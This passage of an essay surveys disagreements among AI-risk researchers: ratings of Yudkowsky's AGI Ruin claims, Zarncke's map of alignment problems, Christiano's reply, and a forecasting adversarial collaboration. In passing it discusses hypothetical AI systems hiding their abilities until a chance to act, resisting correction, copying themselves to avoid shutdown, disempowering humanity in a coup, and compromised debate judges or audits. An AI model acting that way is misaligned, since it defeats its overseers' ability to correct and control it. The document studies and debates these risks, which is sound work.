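| None of these | 14 | Developers must get alignment right on the first critical try (3). |

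The raters accepted some of Yudkowsky's most alarming claims, although they worked for a company that was trying to build advanced AI. They disagreed with him most about how to end the danger. They agreed that somebody had to end it, but not through a single sudden act by a small group. One rater preferred to use AI to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment research. The raters disagreed with each other about claims 4, 5, 7 and 9, which concern cooperation and the limits of weak AI.

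The scores are hard to interpret because each one covers both whether a rater agreed with a claim and how much they thought it added to the risk. According to Krakovna's summary, raters often agreed with a claim as stated but disagreed about the added risk, and many of them then chose a middle rating. Claim 26 is that discovering a medium-strength AI's plan to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger AI without such a plan. All four published comments on it say "mostly agree", but one commenter thought the discovery would transform the debate among companies and governments, and another hoped that tools for reading networks would prevent developers from creating such an AI.

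Claim 23, that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, raises the same problem. The raters largely agreed with it, but some who agreed thought developers could avoid the danger by not building systems that reason purely in this way.

The raters also read different texts, since some saw Yudkowsky's full claims and others saw summaries of one or two sentences. To keep the answers anonymous, the team sorted the ratings for each claim separately, so readers can't tell whether the same people rejected claims 4 and 5. The answers seem to have been linked, because in the comments one rater accepted claim 5 "assuming #4" and others accepted claims 8 and 9 only if claim 5 was true.

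Krakovna offered other groups a copy of the template and hoped they would repeat the exercise. In a later review she wrote that none seemed to have done so, though a few people had asked for the template. She hadn't repeated it at DeepMind either, but she guessed that opinions there were much the same or had moved slightly toward disagreement.

The ratings may still have influenced some research. The team drew seven cruxes from the most controversial claims, then suggested five kinds of work, including better monitoring of AI's abilities and research on limiting consequentialism. Krakovna said in her review the team was working on basically all of them. Some of this work would have happened anyway, since one suggestion was to continue and expand existing work on interpretability.

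### Zarncke's map of open problems

In 2026 two forum users claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning a superintelligence. Gunnar Zarncke, who had earlier compiled a report on AI safety interventions for AE Studio, wanted to know whether the field's research as a whole covered the problem. He made a table with research agendas as rows and open problems as columns, and filled the cells with whatever evidence he could find.

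The columns for some problems were nearly empty. Zarncke suggested that researchers might be neglecting these problems, that the problems might no longer matter, or that he might have made mistakes in the table. The row for his own project seemed to cover every problem. He told readers to treat that row as advertising, because he knew his own work best and could easily see where it fitted.

He also turned each problem into a statement that is either true or false and has to be true for an AI to be safe. He calls these statements "bridges". This forced him to split some familiar problems, so the published list has thirteen. Five of them, in simpler words, are:

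| Problem | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Value learning | The evidence shows what people really want, and not only what makes a system look obedient in training. |
| Corrigibility | A system that accepts correction now will go on doing so under pressure. |
| Audit independence | The checks that people rely on are legitimate, and nobody has captured them. |
| Inner alignment | Any hidden control inside the system is limited, and oversight works even against an adversary. |
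| Deployment safety | A good enough safety case for a particular use really does show that the system is safe. |

Zarncke drew arrows to show which statements follow from others and which ones together support another. He thought progress on problems early in a chain might help with later ones, but warned that logical order doesn't show which problem is easiest to solve.

Zarncke then used AI models to write the structure in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In one example, two AIs debate before a human judge. The code includes a proof that debate picks out the truth if the judge is always right, and another that a single error by the judge can let a false claim win. Zarncke used these proofs to argue that debate needs a separate guarantee that nobody has compromised the judge.

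A commenter who read the code found little of substance in it. The second proof covers only one example, in which both the judge and the result are wrong, and the commenter called this trivial. Another theorem seemed simply to compare whole numbers, with variable names borrowed from debate. In the code's version of debate, a judge could work out the answer without debaters. The commenter also distrusted the large number of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

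Zarncke agreed with much of this. He admitted that he "should not have written it as a general certification theorem", that the other theorem's name was misleading, and that he hadn't rederived the original research on debate. But he defended most of the axioms, saying they were the bridges themselves, which he had proposed as hypotheses for people to check.

His defense is reasonable, but it shows how little the proofs can settle. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true or that a variable called "judge" behaves like a person. For example, the proofs assume that audits can stay independent, which a reader may doubt. The code is still useful in one respect, because Zarncke had to write down every assumption and readers can point to the one they reject.

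Zarncke's map also changed quickly. It first showed a way around five other problems through *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. After feedback from readers, Zarncke revised the table, arrows and evidence on 22 August 2026 and said he no longer saw this idea as a separate route. He had treated it as a black box with no arrows leading into it. Such a box looks independent of every other problem, even if its author hasn't filled in what it depends on.

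### How far the maps agree

The next table shows whether four of these exercises include a question or problem specifically about each subject. For DeepMind, it uses the team's list of seven cruxes, not all 43 claims.

| Subject | Cottier and Shah, 2019 | Bensinger, 2022 | DeepMind team, 2022 | Zarncke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether progress will be sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether people can detect failures or dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
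| Whether advanced AI will be a consequentialist agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whether today's methods lead to AGI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whether an AI can remain correctable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Whether countries or companies can control AI's development | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether AI can help with alignment before it can deceive people | No | No | Yes | No |

Detection is the only topic that appears in all four exercises, if it is defined broadly. Bensinger asked about warning shots, the DeepMind team asked whether people will know how capable their models are, and Zarncke's entry is about audits. The speed of progress appears in every exercise except Zarncke's. He listed what has to be true of a safe system, while the others mostly listed questions about what will happen.

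The agreement is also weaker evidence because these people did not work independently. Shah helped draw the 2019 diagram and worked at DeepMind. Bensinger was Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, and the DeepMind team took its cruxes from Yudkowsky's list. MTAIR's map, which the table leaves out, was based directly on the 2019 diagram.

The last row shows that a map can miss an important question. In 2021 Shah called the usefulness of limited AI for alignment research a major crux, but his 2019 diagram had no question about it.

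### Using them to settle a dispute

Cottier and Shah hoped their diagram would help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. No published discussion shows two opponents using one of these maps to reach agreement. Shah had the diagram by 2021, but he and Yudkowsky still spent days in chat working out where they differed.

A numbered list lets readers dispute a particular claim, as the comments on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* show. Yudkowsky's claim 8 is that methods for solving the problems people want solved will also solve problems they would rather an AI couldn't solve. In his review, lc scored this as wrong, arguing that when companies train a model on one skill, such as programming, it improves at that skill much faster than at others. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had never denied this, and took the claim to mean that an AI good enough to do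 the decisive work will also be good at dangerous things.

The commenter and lc didn't agree, but they found that it would help to know how much of the improvement from training on programming carries over to other work. If most of it stays within programming, lc's view looks better, and if a lot of it carries over, the commenter's does. AI companies could measure this, but lc and the commenter had no figures from them. Another participant sided with lc on this point but said it was hard to judge without numbers.

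The same review drew an objection to lc's treatment of claim 19, which is about whether training can give an AI goals about the world itself and not only its own inputs. He denied misunderstanding the claim, but agreed that his section argued against a weaker version of it and said he would remove the section. As with Zarncke's revision, criticism led an author to correct his own work but did not resolve the larger disagreement.

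A list also makes it easy to judge a claim without the argument it belongs to. Claim 12 is that working at a very high level of intelligence is drastically different from working at a lower one. Lc thought this was weakly true but misleading, because developers only have to adapt their methods from each model to the next. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky meant it as a premise for later claims. Whether it is alarming depends on claim 15, that abilities will probably grow fast and break many safeguards at once. Someone who expects abilities to grow in small steps can accept claim 12 without becoming more pessimistic.

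Lc complained more broadly that the claims in Yudkowsky's list depend largely on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence". Each claim is hard to deny if "powerful" means powerful enough to make it true. The dispute is about whether AI can do enough useful work before it reaches that level, and rating the claims separately can't settle this. Several of the DeepMind raters had complained similarly in 2022, calling claims "misleading" while mostly agreeing with them.

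Yudkowsky also assumes that readers of his list already know why almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power. *AGI Ruin* emphasizes particular technical problems over "the basics", so *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is meant to fill in the background with ten points. The first is that AGI will probably far outperform people immediately or very soon after someone builds it. A person who doubts that could agree with many of the 43 claims and still reject Yudkowsky's conclusion.

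Krakovna suggested that a future survey should ask for two ratings of each claim: whether it is true and what it implies about the risk. Organizers would also need to keep each person's answers together, under a name or code, and ask which claims that person had assumed when rating the others. Readers could then see, for example, whether people reject the need for a pivotal act because they expect governments to cooperate or because they think weaker AI will be enough.

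## Whether the participants changed their minds

Krakovna's ratings and Zarncke's table record opinions at one moment, so they can't show whether arguing changed anyone's mind. The answer also depends on what counts as a change. Two researchers might move toward the same estimate of the risk. They might keep their estimates but settle a narrower claim, such as whether a new program was ahead of the trend. Or they might agree on which question divides them but still answer it differently.

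### Concessions in the 2021 logs

Ngo came closest to changing his conclusion, since he left the debate more worried about AI and less confident in governments. Most other concessions were about narrower claims, such as Christiano's revised estimate for AlphaZero and Yudkowsky's verdict on EfficientZero. Neither man's view of takeoff depended on the point he gave up.

In other exchanges, participants only learned what the other person meant. When Ngo asked what consequentialism had predicted, Yudkowsky thought he wanted proof that the idea was powerful. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo agreed that "powerful" was the wrong word and stopped using it, because he only wanted to test whether the idea was precise. Yudkowsky then understood why Ngo wanted predictions, but Ngo still hadn't received any.

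The emails about Shah's summary went much the same way. When Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of safe AI alignment researchers, Ngo had to ask whether he was rejecting the view itself or Shah's account of it. Yudkowsky said he meant the view. Shah then suggested a more careful wording of Yudkowsky's position: an AI that helps with alignment research enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already. This wording was better because it showed that they disagreed about how much help an AI can give before it becomes dangerous.

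### Christiano's list of June 2022

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them. On several subjects he accepted much of Yudkowsky's case but still disagreed with him.

| Subject | Where Christiano agrees | Where he disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Once AI has a large impact, the world will probably become unrecognizable within years, and possibly within months | AI will get better at improving itself gradually, with no crucial threshold |
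| Learning from failure | Developers must get alignment right on the first critical try | They can learn a lot from experiments before that try |
| Training | No reward that developers could build into training would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible | Developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so it need not face one drastic change |
| Politics | Preventing powerful AI would take coordination of a kind that has often failed | Ordinary policy work is still much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks survival is |

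Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He says that in 2019 he thought humanity had about even odds of rising to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes, but that the response to COVID made him less confident. In *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, a forum reader concluded that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed more than the reader had thought.

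Several of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky are about what training selects for. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to act. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so gradient descent selects against systems that hold back. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can build nanomachines.

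He also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

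Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. In his view, aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk, and using up "free energy", his term for opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. A commenter doubted that people would let an aligned AI do this. People might not trust it with their nuclear weapons or let it break laws and cross borders, whereas a hostile AI would do all of these things. A hostile AI might also do something nobody else would want, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

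Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but draws conclusions much stronger than his arguments support. For example, he thinks MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is little evidence that the idea is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He added that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano. Yudkowsky later did better on their Olympiad bet.

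### The replies

Yudkowsky's other opponents mostly sided with Christiano. Ngo strongly endorsed many of Christiano's points, and Shah agreed with almost all of them. Shah objected to a claim that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete well before it understood most of the world better than people do. He thought "obsolete" was a very high bar, and Christiano withdrew the claim.

Another researcher told Yudkowsky that *AGI Ruin* had made alignment look easier, because he had expected it to reveal new obstacles and it didn't.

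Yudkowsky and Christiano narrowed one dispute in the comments. Christiano had understood Yudkowsky to doubt that developers could train a powerful system by having it imitate human thought. Yudkowsky said they certainly could, but that in the limit they would get a powerful planner that works out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that the important question was whether such a planner acquires bad goals before or after the system becomes superhuman. He thought existing language models planned mainly by imitating human planning, and that each stronger model of this kind was weak evidence that the change would come late. He started from about even odds and asked Yudkowsky for an argument that would change his estimate.

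*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 2023) traces most of the disagreements to three questions: how fast takeoff will be, whether developers can align AI by refining today's methods, and what kind of argument deserves trust. Its author leans toward Yudkowsky's side.

The review also describes how someone could accept Christiano's smooth curves and still expect a sudden change of pace. Christiano had modeled AI progress with an equation in which growth is proportional to the square of the current level, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Starting from level *x*, the level becomes infinite after time 1/(*kx*). The reviewer adds a second curve for AI designed to improve itself, which starts lower but climbs faster. If its *k* is ten times as large, then when it overtakes the old curve, the level of ability doesn't jump, but the time left until infinity falls to a tenth, for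 example from five years to six months. The mathematics shows that this is possible, but not that any such design exists.

The reviewer describes Christiano as thinking that there is a plan for alignment, but Christiano's own comments under the list are gloomier. He wrote that nobody really has a plan that would work with an acceptably high probability and also hold up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. That is close to Yudkowsky's view of existing plans, though Christiano doesn't conclude that failure is nearly certain.

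### What they have said since

The reviewer had grouped Yudkowsky with people who want to solve alignment on paper before anyone builds a dangerous system. Yudkowsky objected that theory wouldn't work either, and neither would adjusting weak, safe systems and hoping their behavior carries over. He wrote that "humanity needs to back off and augment intelligence before proceeding". When asked how more intelligent people would solve the problem, he said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment further. The reviewer corrected the description.

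Yudkowsky's advice has changed since 2021, when he recommended building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in private, but his view of the danger has not softened. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international halt to its development, which *AGI Ruin* treats as out of reach. This doesn't necessarily mean Yudkowsky now expects governments to agree to a halt, since a person who has given up on the technical plans may support one even at poor odds.

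Christiano's 2022 list says that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. In September 2026 he said he expects people to lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment. The two statements are similar, so the later one may not show that he moved toward Yudkowsky.

His expected dates did seem to move earlier. In February 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. In a comment under the June list, he gave a "singularity" about a 40% chance by then, without explaining the difference. A reader thought that if he came to put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and a much higher risk.

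Cotra changed her forecast more openly. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her reasons included some surprisingly fast progress and her new view that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to count as transformative. The earlier date meant she expected the problem sooner, but it didn't imply that the problem was harder to solve.

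Shah has kept the view of progress that he defended in 2021. He was first author of DeepMind's April 2025 plan for AGI safety, which assumes that AI's general abilities won't leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The plan also relies on AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, which was the purpose of the debate scheme he had described to Yudkowsky.

### A controlled attempt

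Nobody measured the participants' opinions before and after the 2021 conversations. The Forecasting Research Institute did measure its participants' opinions before and after an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

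The team recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The team asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

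| | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate, before and after | 0.10%, then 0.12% | 25%, then 20% |
| Mean estimate, before and after | 0.54%, then 0.46% | 28.4%, then 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on AI and related material. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Most skeptics also attended sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

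Little of the small convergence in the medians came from the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which the project didn't count as a catastrophe if enough people survived. The sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, the median rose slightly while the mean fell.

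### How much a crux was worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each participant could expect to learn from the answer to each one, which they call the crux's *value of information*.

They illustrate this with an invented participant called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate will rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. A change from an old probability *p* to a new one *q* is worth

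*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

with logarithms to base 10. The rise to 28% is worth 0.0080 and the fall to 15.7% is worth 0.0027. Weighted by how likely Alice thinks each one is, they average 0.0045. If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, the answer would be worth 0.217 on the same scale. The question is therefore worth about 2% as much as the oracle.

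That question would have ranked among the best for the worried group. A similar real question asked whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was also one of the best at bringing the two sides together. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If the answer was yes, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

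The dispute in this project was also wider than the one among alignment researchers. Most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters who thought extinction very unlikely, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents in 2021 worked on alignment and already took the danger seriously. The team had also chosen people who disagreed strongly and were willing to cooperate. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about what would happen if Shah and Yudkowsky spent eight weeks looking for cruxes.

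### Why they moved so little

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for low risk. But a person can list an argument correctly without fully understanding it. Ngo could describe Yudkowsky's reasoning well but wasn't sure that its central concept was well defined.

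The time horizon of the forecasts explains more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. When the team asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group. The groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do great harm than on whether it would cause a catastrophe this century.

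Skeptics with very low estimates also can't expect to change their minds much without being inconsistent. A person's present estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. So someone at 0.1% can't think they have more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

Even large mistakes about the near future may not change participants' minds. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late, and the superforecasters were further off. Yet in the 2023 project, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't.

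*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives some independent support to this explanation. It analyzes what leading supporters and critics of AI said about existential risk, jobs and relationships on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts and much less about morals. But podcast guests may leave their moral assumptions unstated, so the analysis could underestimate their moral disagreement.

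The participants also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics distrusted these arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds, while the worried participants gave the arguments more weight. More hours of debate will do little to persuade someone who discounts that kind of argument. Alignment researchers have a milder version of the same dispute. Christiano, who relies on a good deal of theory himself, says that Yudkowsky's treatment of generalization is too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away.

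The team selected people who strongly disagreed, so anyone the usual arguments could easily persuade had probably left one group or the other before the project began. Complete changes of mind are rare in such projects anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said that each theory had evolved a little, or that they had learned when each one holds. These results are self-reported, and many of these scholars could run experiments together, which is hard to do for events in 2100.

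Public commitment could also keep people from changing their minds. When a researcher mentioned having written a private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asked why it was private, and whether people were afraid to disagree openly until Christiano had done so. Another forum user pointed out that many people's jobs and funding depend on Yudkowsky being wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have a lot to lose by changing their minds. But the participants in the 2023 project, who appear in the report under pseudonyms, had much less to lose and hardly changed their minds either.

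Loyalty to a group can affect people even without publicity. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would change their views on AI risk, and for the median worried participant it was whether highly respected alignment researchers would. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if those researchers changed their minds and rise to about 32% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, and not simply copy their peers. It is sensible to treat people whose judgment one trusts this way, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group can keep its opinion long after the evidence has changed. Organizers could check for this by asking people for their estimates privately, before they hear what their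 colleagues now think.
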